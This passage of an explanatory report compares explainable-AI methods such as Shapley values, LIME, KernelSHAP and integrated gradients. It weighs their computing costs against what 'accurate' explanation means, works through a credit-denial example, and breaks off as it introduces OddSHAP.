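# Are more expensive explanations of AI models worth their cost?

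## What are explanation methods, and what does it mean for one to be accurate?

Explanation methods, or explainers, are procedures that give people some account of why a trained machine-learning model produced its output. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees carry out too many operations for anyone to follow by reading their parameters, so researchers in explainable AI have built tools that return a simpler summary, such as a ranked list of the inputs that mattered. An explainer can require as little as one extra run of the model or as much as weeks of computing. Whether the extra computation produces a better explanation depends on what "better" means, and people use the word in several incompatible ways.

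### A declined loan

Suppose a bank's model takes 20 facts about a loan applicant, such as income, missed payments and recent credit inquiries, and returns a probability of default. The bank declines anyone whose probability is above a cutoff. In the United States, it must be able to give reasons for declining them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) says the resulting notices list no more than four "specific reasons", with sample wordings such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The model returns only a probability, so the bank needs an explainer to supply the reasons.

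The usual product is an attribution, which is a score for each input feature that says how much it contributed to the output. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, worked one through at the bank Wells Fargo, with ten features instead of 20 and simulated data that imitate credit card applications. Their cutoff was a 25% predicted chance of default, and the applicant came out at 29.4%. They compared this person with a reference applicant, a made-up profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, whose predicted chance was 1.6%. In log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the scale on which such models usually add things up) the two are 3.24 apart, and the attribution divides that gap among the features:

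| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit product | 1.928 | 59.5% |
| Credit inquiries, last 12 months | 1.010 | 31.2% |
| Credit card inquiries, last 24 months | 0.186 | 5.7% |
| Average card balance | 0.112 | 3.5% |
| Two measures of credit utilisation | 0.013 | 0.4% |
| Total balance | −0.008 | −0.2% |
| Three measures of missed payments | 0 | 0% |

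A notice based on this table would name a short credit history and too many inquiries.

The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Start with the reference applicant, switch the features one at a time to the declined applicant's values, and write down how far the log-odds move at each switch. The size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

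$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the others keep the reference values. Each subset S requires one run of the model. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the bank's 20 features have 1,048,576. Nair and colleagues still call that many runs tractable. At one millisecond each, one after another, they take about 17 minutes per applicant.

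### Inputs, training examples and internals

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature attribution alongside two related methods. Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples influenced an output. In the bank's case, it would estimate which past borrowers' records led the model to rate applicants like this one as risky. Component attribution scores the model's internal parts, such as single neurons or whole layers. Related methods try to identify what those parts represent, such as whether a pattern of activity inside the network tracks financial distress.

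Zhang and colleagues argue that all of these methods rest on the same few techniques: changing something and watching the output, following gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. That seems right, but the amount of computation required differs enormously. Changing an input feature takes one run of the model, whereas removing a training example and seeing what changes requires training the model again.

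### What an explanation costs

The basic unit of computation in this report is the model call, which is one run of the explained model on one input. Some explainers also need backward passes, which compute how sensitive the output is to every feature of the input at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, a gradient method needs only one or a few forward and backward passes, while a method that disturbs features separately needs at least as many model calls as there are features. But a backward pass requires access to the model's parameters, which an auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores does not have.

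Wall-clock time is a separate measure from the number of model calls, because a bank with enough hardware can run thousands of calls at once. When a language model produces or reads the explanation, providers charge by the token, which is a word fragment. Memory and storage matter most for training data attribution. An explainer that keeps a gradient for each training example must store as many numbers per example as the model has parameters, unless it compresses them.

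Explanation methods also differ in how much computation they need upfront and how much they need for each explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe explainers that train a separate network once, after which each explanation takes a single pass. If that training takes as much computation as a million model calls, and the alternative method uses 1,000 calls per applicant, the trained network requires less computation overall after about 1,000 applicants. A bank would reach that number quickly, but a researcher studying five strange predictions would use less computation with the alternative.

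An explanation also takes the reader's time. An applicant can understand four reasons in a few seconds, but 20 signed decimals on a log-odds scale take much longer, and she may learn nothing from them.

### Three senses of accuracy

Calling an explanation accurate can mean that its numbers are right. Estimation error is the gap between the computed explanation and its target quantity, which is the exact value the explainer is meant to compute. In the Wells Fargo example, the target is the Shapley value against one particular reference applicant. Running all 1,024 combinations leaves no estimation error. An explainer that sampled 100 of them might return 1.8 for credit age instead of the exact 1.928, and a larger sample would narrow the gap.

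Or they may mean fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many authors call this "faithfulness" or "correctness". Fidelity concerns only the model, so if the bank's model relies on a foolish pattern in the data, a faithful explanation reports that pattern.

The remaining sense is usefulness to a person. A common measure is forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that machine learning researchers usually skip this step in their evaluations and assume that higher fidelity brings better understanding.

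There is also a theoretical reason to distinguish usefulness from fidelity. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) observe in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that an explanation can be true and still trivial. They call an explanation informative if the models that would produce both this applicant's score and this explanation form a less complex set than all the models that would produce the score. By that standard, a gradient is uninformative about a function known only to be differentiable, and Shapley values are uninformative about an arbitrary decision tree. Gradients become informative if the function is also known to be smooth enough, and Shapley values if the tree is known to be shallow enough. This standard is stricter than most users would apply, but it shows that an explanation may be true for one input and still support very few conclusions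 about the model.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the explainer runs again. Differences between reruns come from random sampling, so more computing removes them. Differences between two nearly identical applicants may be accurate, because the model's output may change sharply between them. A stable explainer isn't necessarily a good one, since an explainer that gave every applicant the same four reasons would be perfectly stable.

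### How researchers test fidelity

Nobody can look up what drives a large model's output, so tests of an explanation's accuracy are indirect. The most popular pair is deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces features with a neutral value, starting from the one with the highest attribution, and runs the model after each replacement. If the attribution found the features that matter, the output should fall sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve of output against features replaced. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores features in the same order, and the output should recover quickly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a short list of features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the listed features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else.

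Another approach treats the attribution as a small linear model of the big one and measures its error nearby. For a random disturbance I of the input x, the attribution φ predicts that the output f will change by φ·I. Averaging the squared misses gives a score known as infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\right]$$

A third kind of test uses data in which the researcher planted the answer. If only one stretch of a signal separates class A from class B, a good attribution should highlight that stretch, and the test measures how much the highlighted part overlaps with it. Some papers also check completeness, which means that the attribution scores add up to the difference in output they are supposed to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property built in, such as Shapley values, pass automatically.

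These tests can favour different explanations even in a toy example. Suppose a model's score for declining an applicant is 0.8 if the applicant has a bankruptcy or a past default on file, plus 0.1 for a recent inquiry. An applicant with all three gets a score of 0.9. One explanation for that score is the bankruptcy, and another is the inquiry. The bankruptcy does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the bankruptcy gives a score of 0.8, while keeping only the inquiry gives 0.1. The inquiry does better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.1, while removing the bankruptcy changes nothing as the past default still triggers the 0.8.

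Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They don't regard this as measurement noise, because a list of features can mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and each test is based on one of those meanings. On this view, no single test is correct in general, and anyone choosing one should justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

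The choice of "neutral value" is another problem. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as black, grey, noise or blur. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler. The same thing happened with a plain linear model, whose workings are fully known. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so methods that report this product rank highest. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, so methods that report the weight alone rank highest. Insertion rankings varied less across fillers, but for a bad reason: about 80% of the insertion score came from images so degraded that they resembled nothing in the model's normal data.

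Planted answers avoid the filler problem, but Baer and colleagues point out that a model can reach high accuracy on such data without using the planted feature. An explainer that correctly describes that model then gets a low overlap score. Some checks also take a lot of computing. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a comparison of image explainers, reports insertion and deletion on 1,000 images but cuts the set to 100 for its tests of robustness to noise because of the computing involved.

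### An exact answer to the wrong question

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) separates two decisions that software packages tend to bundle: how to represent a missing feature, which determines the quantity to be estimated, and how to estimate that quantity in reasonable time. More computing reduces estimation error, but it doesn't help if the chosen quantity is wrong for the question being asked.

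Their example is a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs, explained against a reference input, or baseline, of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, the attribution for a man's gender is 0, so gender seems not to matter. If the data code men as 1, an equivalent model with identical predictions gives an attribution of −10. Both figures are exact, and they differ only because zero happens to mean "male" in one dataset and "female" in the other.

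The Wells Fargo table has the same problem to a lesser degree. The cutoff, a 25% chance of default, is −1.10 in log-odds. The applicant scored −0.88, so she missed it by 0.22. But the gap explained in the table is 3.24, because the reference applicant has a 1.6% chance of default. About 93% of that gap is between a borderline pass and an excellent customer. Nair and colleagues picked that reference for illustration and list others, including the nearest point on the decision boundary. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the boundary suits a denial notice better, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval.

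The choice of reference applicants can change the main reason given for a denial, even when the model stays the same. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) computed exact Shapley values for declined applicants in simulated credit data, with the features in six groups, 64 model calls per reference and 50 references per applicant. They drew the references from applicants who had narrowly passed, either at random or by similarity to the person declined. For one applicant, chosen as an extreme case, missed payments contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07 against the random group. Against the similar group, missed payments contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14, so the main reason for the denial changed from missed payments to revolving credit. Across all declined applicants, the main reason changed for 32%. Replacing the fitted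 model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. US regulations do not settle which reference group to use, since their official examples include comparisons both with applicants near the passing score and with all applicants.

Choices other than the baseline can also make an explanation inaccurate. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing explainers differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the summary misleads. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments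 and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it. Scoring each feature by the effect of removing it alone fixes this case, but it fails when an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger the same penalty. Removing one fault then changes nothing, so both score zero.

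Some explanations take more computing because of what they are meant to measure. Filling in missing features with values that are realistic given the rest of the record avoids impossible applicants, such as one with a two-year-old credit file and a fifteen-year-old loan. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that this takes more computing than drawing values at random. It also changes what the explanation measures. As Chen and colleagues explain, this version spreads credit for the prediction among correlated features, including ones the model never uses. It would therefore be a worse choice, despite the extra computing, for a bank that must list the factors its model actually scored.

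## How much computing does each common method need?

The common explanation methods need different amounts of computing mainly because they run the model different numbers of times. A plain gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. KernelSHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, can take more than 200,000 forward passes to explain one loan decision. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) point out in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* that pass counts, unlike running time and energy use, hardly depend on hardware or programming details. This makes them the fairest starting point for a comparison.

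### Methods that follow gradients

The simplest attribution method is the plain gradient, also called saliency. It takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. The backward pass gives the output's sensitivity to every feature at once, so a small photograph with 49,152 pixel values needs the same two passes as a loan application with 20 facts. Each additional output the user wants explained requires another backward pass.

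Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers turn a picture into a stack of coarse maps, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. It computes gradients back only to one chosen layer. It then averages the gradient over each map, multiplies the map by that average, and adds the results into a heatmap. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, slightly less computing than a plain gradient.

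Gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the gradients of several copies of the input, each with random noise added. It takes as much computing as a single gradient multiplied by the number of copies. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) used 20 copies in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which means 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

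Integrated gradients addresses a different weakness. Suppose a default score rises by 0.1 for each missed payment up to three and then stays flat. For an applicant with six missed payments the gradient is zero, because a seventh would change nothing, even though missed payments have added 0.3 to the score. Integrated gradients computes the gradient at many points on a straight line between a baseline and the applicant. Here the baseline is zero missed payments. The slope is 0.1 along half of that line and zero along the other half, so it averages 0.05, and multiplying by the six payments gives 0.3. In general, with baseline x̄ and s steps:

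$$\phi_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_i}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\left(\bar{x} + \frac{k}{s}(x-\bar{x})\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. According to Schwarzenberg and colleagues, the method's inventors reported that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. Captum, a widely used software library, has a version of the method that uses 50 steps by default, according to its *Layer Attribution* documentation. Mikriukov and colleagues also used 50.

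When people combine these methods, the amounts of computing multiply. Mikriukov and colleagues also ran a smoothed form of integrated gradients with 50 noisy copies. At 50 steps per copy, that takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes, so even a gradient method can require a lot of computing.

All of these methods need the model's weights and useful gradients. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* limits its gradient methods to differentiable models. An ensemble of decision trees isn't differentiable because its output changes in steps, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Credit models are often tree ensembles, as in the simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov. A bank with such a model can't use plain gradients, even with full access to the model.

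### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion replaces one feature with a neutral value, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. For 20 features, this takes 20 model calls plus one for the original input. Photographs have too many pixels for this to be practical, and a single pixel rarely matters, so the explainer slides a square patch across the picture and covers many pixels at once. The user controls the number of calls by choosing how far the patch moves at each step. On a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a patch of 8 by 8 takes 256 calls if it moves 8 pixels at a time, 961 if it moves 4, and 14,641 if it moves one.

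LIME fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the original near one input. It works as follows:

1. Generate many altered versions of the applicant.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance d from the real applicant, usually exp(−d²/2ν²), where ν sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear regression to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the attribution.

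All the model calls happen in step 2, before the weights matter. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, give a default neighbourhood size of about 2.37. At that size, a version at distance 1 has a weight of 0.91 and one at distance 5 has a weight of 0.11, but each requires one model call.

Mikriukov and colleagues report that LIME usually uses between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, and they used 5,000. Wang and colleagues used 1,000. Both groups describe their setting as the default, so a published running time for LIME means little without the number of samples.

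KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear regression, but it chooses its altered inputs so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. It picks a subset S of the features, keeps the applicant's values for those, and treats the others as missing. Most models can't take an input with gaps, so it fills them from a background dataset, for example records of past applicants. It makes one complete row for each background record, runs the model on all of them, and averages the outputs. That average is the v(S) in the Shapley formula. After doing this for many subsets, it regresses the averages on which features were present, with the weights

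$$w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where M is the number of features. With 20 features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.05 and a subset of ten about 0.000001, so the nearly empty and nearly full subsets dominate the fit.

The default number of subsets in SHAP, the software library that popularised the method, is 2M + 2,048. For 20 features that makes 2,088. The number of model calls is the number of subsets times the number of background rows:

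$$\text{calls} = (2M + 2048) \times B$$

With a single reference applicant, B is 1 and the explanation takes 2,088 calls. With 100 background rows, the setting Mikriukov and colleagues used, it takes 208,800. For models with fewer than 12 features, KernelSHAP's default number of samples exceeds the number of possible feature subsets. The ten-feature Wells Fargo model has 1,024 subsets, so KernelSHAP can run them all.

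The multiplication by B is easy to overlook because SHAP's documentation describes the setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model for each prediction, which sounds like the total. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to software that uses the same library, describes it as the number of subsets, and the arithmetic above follows that reading. SHAP's documentation also advises users with larger problems to use a single reference value or condense the background data into a few typical rows. This saves much computing but, like any change of reference applicants, changes the quantity being estimated.

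Another way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a few random orders of the features instead of all of them. Schwarzenberg and colleagues calculate that 20 orders take 10,240 passes for a text of 512 tokens. KernelSHAP at its default setting would take 3,072 calls for the same text with one baseline.

### Explaining one million predictions

Suppose the bank wants an explanation for each of a million decisions. A forward pass takes one millisecond, a backward pass takes two, and the machine does one pass at a time. Making the predictions takes about 17 minutes. The table shows how long it takes to explain them for a model with 20 features.

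| Method and setting | Forward passes per explanation | Backward passes per explanation | Access needed | Time for one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | Weights | 50 minutes |
| Grad-CAM (image networks only) | 1 | Part of 1 | Weights | Under 50 minutes |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 21 | 0 | Queries | 6 hours |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | 20 | 20 | Weights | 17 hours |
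| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | Weights | 42 hours |
| KernelSHAP, 1 background row | 2,088 | 0 | Queries | 24 days |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 0 | Queries | 58 days |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background rows | 208,800 | 0 | Queries | 6.6 years |

The computing needed varies by a factor of about 70,000 across the table. Much of that variation comes from settings that a user may never have looked at. For example, with one or two background rows KernelSHAP needs less computing than LIME, but with three or more it needs more.

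The rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass comes from training, where the backward pass also computes a gradient for every weight. An explainer needs only the gradients that lead back to the input, so its backward pass may take closer to the same amount of computing as a forward pass. The plain gradient would then take 33 minutes and integrated gradients 28 hours, which hardly changes the comparison.

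The assumption of one pass at a time matters much more. The altered inputs for LIME and KernelSHAP don't depend on each other, and neither do the steps of integrated gradients, so a graphics processor can run hundreds at once if they fit in its memory. If they don't fit, software such as Captum splits the steps into chunks and runs them in turn. Fifty-eight machines could also finish the LIME job in a day. The bank would wait less but still pay for 58 days of machine time.

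Explanations take far more time and money for large language models. If one call takes a second, a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples takes 83 minutes without parallel calls. If the prompt is 500 tokens long and the provider charges by the token, the bank also pays for 2.5 million tokens to explain one answer. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) calls LIME and SHAP impractical for language models unless only a handful of predictions need explaining. It adds that gradient methods are quicker but require the weights, which most commercial providers don't release. The quicker methods are therefore often unavailable for the models that cost the most per call.

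### Running times in practice

Wang and colleagues give an unusually full account of how much computing their explanations needed. They tested whether business researchers can use SHAP and LIME to learn about the world rather than about a model, using 81 simulated datasets with 10, 20 or 30 features. They trained 22 models on each dataset. For each model, they explained 100 test cases and six altered copies of each case, which makes 700 explanations per model and about 1.25 million in all.

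In one experiment, which used 12 XGBoost tree ensembles per dataset, SHAP took about 30 seconds per explanation. In the other, which used ten high-accuracy models from a mix of model families, it took about 90 seconds. The SHAP explanations took 27.6 days in total on an 80-core server running up to 30 processes in parallel. A single process would have needed more than two years. Training all the models took 7.5 days on a workstation. LIME took about 0.1 seconds per explanation, or a little over an hour of server time in total.

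Wang and colleagues explained 100 of the 1,000 test cases in each dataset because they judged the full set computationally infeasible. At their own rates, the full set would have taken about nine months.

Wang and colleagues don't name the SHAP variant behind these times, but KernelSHAP is the most likely candidate. They mention drawing 500 background rows and discuss the setting for the number of samples, which exists in KernelSHAP but not in TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees. The timings also fit KernelSHAP. With 20 features and 500 background rows, it runs the model on 1,044,000 rows per explanation, about a thousand times as many as LIME with 1,000 samples, and the measured times differ by a factor of 300 to 900. This evidence is circumstantial, but TreeSHAP would be unlikely to take 30 seconds per prediction on an XGBoost model. If they used KernelSHAP, most of the 27.6 days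 came from the 500 background rows, and using 50 would have cut the total to about three days.

Uncertainty about the variant also explains why published comparisons contradict each other. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) states that LIME is much faster than SHAP, "especially with tree-based models". In *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), Mougan, State and colleagues timed the two on tree-based XGBoost models with randomly generated data and found that LIME was considerably slower, and that the gap widened as they added rows or features. They used TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees without running the model on thousands of altered inputs. LIME doesn't use that structure, so it generates new samples and fits a new regression for every prediction.

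LIME is therefore faster than KernelSHAP with a typical background dataset, but not faster than TreeSHAP. The claim that LIME is faster than SHAP is most misleading for tree models, because they can use TreeSHAP. SHAP's speed depends on the variant, the model and the number of background rows, so calling it slow or fast without naming them is not very informative.

Even the 0.1 seconds for LIME is far below the table's five seconds, which assumes 5,000 samples at a millisecond each. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 samples, which lowers the estimate to one second. The remaining tenfold difference is presumably because small models score large batches of rows quickly. The table is a fair guide to how the methods compare on one model, but anyone planning a budget should time a few explanations on their own model.

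### Energy use

Schwarzenberg and colleagues argue that explaining a model's predictions can use more energy than training the model and making the predictions combined. If training takes T passes through the model, each prediction takes one, and explaining each prediction takes k, explanations overtake the rest after T/(k − 1) predictions. In their example, a classifier trains ten times on each of 100,000 examples, which takes a million forward and a million backward passes. With 20-step integrated gradients, k is 40, and explanations overtake the rest after about 51,000 predictions. With Shapley sampling on 512 tokens, they do so after 195.

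The reasoning is sound, but it counts passes as if they all used the same energy, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues did not measure energy at the crossover. Equal numbers of passes can use quite different amounts of electricity. A processor that scores a thousand rows in one batch generally uses less energy per row than one that scores them one at a time, so KernelSHAP's 208,800 calls need not use 208,800 times the energy of one call.

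Actual measurements are scarce. *The Cost of Understanding* examined the energy consumption of machine-learning models with CodeCarbon, a program that estimates the electricity use and emissions of computing jobs. Its results cover models optimised using explainability or by reducing the number of features, not the energy that LIME or integrated gradients needs per explanation. There seems to be no sound measurement that compares the common explainers on the same model and hardware.

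If the machine in the million-prediction example draws a constant 300 watts, plain gradients use 0.25 kilowatt-hours, which is a trivial amount. Integrated gradients use 12.5 kilowatt-hours, and LIME uses about 417, more than many households use in a month. These rough estimates also depend on the assumption that the machine does one pass at a time.

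## How much accuracy does more computing buy within one method?

For explainers that sample at random, halving the estimation error takes about four times as many model calls, so the first few thousand calls reduce the error far more than the next hundred thousand. Shapley values are the best test case because exact algorithms exist for some models, such as decision trees, which lets researchers measure how far an estimate is from the exact value.

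### The square-root law

The earlier formula for the Shapley value is equivalent to a plain average over all d! orders in which the d features could switch to the declined applicant's values:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here π is one order, and P is the set of features that switch before feature i in that order. P equals S in |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the orders, which explains the weights in the earlier version.

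Twenty features can be switched in about 2.4 quintillion orders, but the model's output depends only on which features have switched, so the exact calculation needs only one model call for each of the 2²⁰ subsets. Each further feature doubles the number of calls. At one millisecond per call, the calculation takes 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

Permutation sampling averages over m random orders instead of all of them. Each order takes d model calls, one per switch. Every order starts from the same reference applicant, which adds only one call, so *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) counts md + 1 calls in total.

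Let σ be the standard deviation of a feature's contribution from one order to the next. The m sampled contributions are independent draws whose mean is the Shapley value, so their average has a variance of σ²/m. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error. With c model calls in total,

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{c}}$$

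Suppose σ is 0.2 in log-odds for each of the bank's 20 features, and there is a single reference applicant.

| Random orders | Model calls | Standard error | Time at 1 ms per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 2 seconds |
| 400 | 8,001 | 0.01 | 8 seconds |
| 10,000 | 200,001 | 0.002 | 3 minutes |
| All | 1,048,576 | 0 | 17 minutes |

Reducing the error from 0.02 to 0.002 takes 100 times as many calls. At an error of 0.002, the bank uses a fifth of the computing that the exact answer would take.

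The value of σ depends on how strongly the features interact. If a model just adds up its features, each one contributes the same amount in every order, so σ is zero and a single order of 21 calls gives the exact answer. If missed payments count for more when the credit history is short, their contribution depends on which of the two features switches first, and σ rises. Two models with 20 features can therefore need very different numbers of calls for the same accuracy.

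The standard error can mislead when the sample is small. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) points out that the usual confidence interval for sampled Shapley values is guaranteed only as the number of samples approaches infinity, not for any finite number. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the log-odds in 2% of orders and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.02. A sample of 20 orders has a 67% chance of missing the effect, in which case the estimate and its estimated standard error would both be zero.

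Sampling more orders also doesn't reduce errors in the model outputs themselves. A bank might save time by querying a smaller model that approximates the real one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if the smaller model's output is off by at most ε on every subset, the Shapley values can be off by up to 2ε.

### Rankings settle before values do

A denial notice lists reasons in words, so the bank needs to know which features rank highest and has little use for scores accurate to three decimal places. Identifying the top features usually takes much less computing.

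Suppose the Shapley values of two features are 0.10 apart. After 100 orders, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028. The true gap is 3.5 times as large, so the chance of ranking the features in the wrong order is about 1 in 5,000. Another 198,000 calls would make the estimates more precise but almost certainly leave the order unchanged. A gap of 0.10 is realistic. In the Wells Fargo table, the contribution of average card balance, the fourth largest, differs by that much from the contribution of the two measures of credit utilisation combined.

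Features with nearly equal values are much harder to rank. With a gap of 0.01, the same 2,001 calls leave a 36% chance of the wrong order, and reducing that chance to 1 in 5,000 takes about 200,000 calls. *Shapley Context Pruning* also proves that enough random orders will identify the top K features with any chosen probability. The only gap that matters in that theorem is the one between the K-th value and the next. A bank that names four reasons should therefore look at the gap between the fourth and fifth. If those two are nearly tied, a lot of extra computing would only show which is slightly better.

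### Getting more from the same number of calls

Permutation sampling uses its model calls inefficiently, because each call helps to estimate the scores of at most two features, the one just switched and the one switched next. KernelSHAP fits all the scores in one weighted regression, so each call helps to estimate every score.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) studied how quickly the regression approaches the exact Shapley values. They built an unbiased version, whose average over many runs equals the exact values, and proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled subsets. They couldn't prove this for the original, but its variance followed the same pattern in their experiments. Both versions therefore follow the square-root law. On four datasets, though, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as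 the original to reach the same error, because its variance was higher and the original's bias was negligible.

Their other proposal, paired sampling, worked far better. Whenever the explainer runs the model on a subset of the features, it also runs it on the remaining features. Pairing cut the number of samples that the original KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of about nine.

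Researchers took several years to explain why pairing helps so much. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds when exactly one of two flags has switched, and adds nothing when both or neither have. Whichever flag switches first adds 1 and the other takes it away again, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Random subsets nevertheless return a mixture of zeros and ones, which shows up as noise. A subset and its complement always return the same value for this effect, so with pairs it cancels exactly. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove the general rule. Shapley values depend only on the odd part of v, which is the part that changes sign between a subset and its complement:

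$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(S) - v(D \setminus S)\bigr]$$

Pairing makes the regression fit this part separately from everything irrelevant.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, showed that KernelSHAP with pairs recovers the exact values when no interaction involves more than two features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended this result by proving that, for any model, KernelSHAP with pairs gives the same estimates as a regression that includes a term for every pair of features. With 20 features, the user gets the benefit of 190 extra terms without fitting them.

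Leverage SHAP changes which subsets the explainer samples. With 20 features, about 30% of KernelSHAP's random draws contain either one feature or 19, and under 3% contain ten. Leverage SHAP first picks a subset size at random, with equal chances for every size from 1 to 19, and then picks a random subset of that size. It corrects for the difference in the regression weights. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, prove that, for an allowed error ε and a failure probability δ, about

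$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}$$

subsets are enough, up to a constant factor, where n is now the number of features. With probability 1 − δ, the estimates then satisfy

$$\|\tilde{\phi} - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where γ measures how badly a purely additive model fits v. The number of subsets grows only slightly faster than the number of features, while the exact calculation doubles with every feature. But the square-root law is still there. Once the second term dominates, halving the error means dividing ε by four, which takes four times as many subsets.

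The guarantee is less useful for deciding how many model calls to make. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, and nobody knows γ before running the model, so the bank can't use it to determine whether 2,000 calls are enough. The guarantee also limits only the combined error across all features, so a feature with a small contribution could still have a large percentage error. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small percentage error is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They add that later work proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP too.

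Musco and Witter compared three estimators using ten subsets per feature. On census data about income, the typical error of plain KernelSHAP was about 24% of the overall size of the attributions. The error was 10% for the version in the SHAP library, which already pairs its subsets and avoids repeats, and 6% for Leverage SHAP. On data about communities and crime, the figures were 34%, 15% and 12%, in the same order. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the squared error of the library version. Under the square-root law, doubling the number of model calls would have about the same effect. Anyone who uses the SHAP library already gets most of Leverage SHAP's improvement over plain KernelSHAP.

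### Richer fits and what they add to the computing

PolySHAP fits interactions directly by adding terms for groups of features to a regression that has one term per feature. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members to recover the Shapley values. Pairing already covers groups of two, so the added terms help only once they include groups of three. Including every group of up to three features makes 1,350 terms for 20 features, and the explainer must run more subsets than there are terms. For 101 features it makes 171,801 terms, far above the 20,000 subsets that Fumagalli, Witter and Musco allowed in their tests. They could therefore include only a small share of the three-way terms, and the improvement was modest.

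OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, avoids most of those terms:

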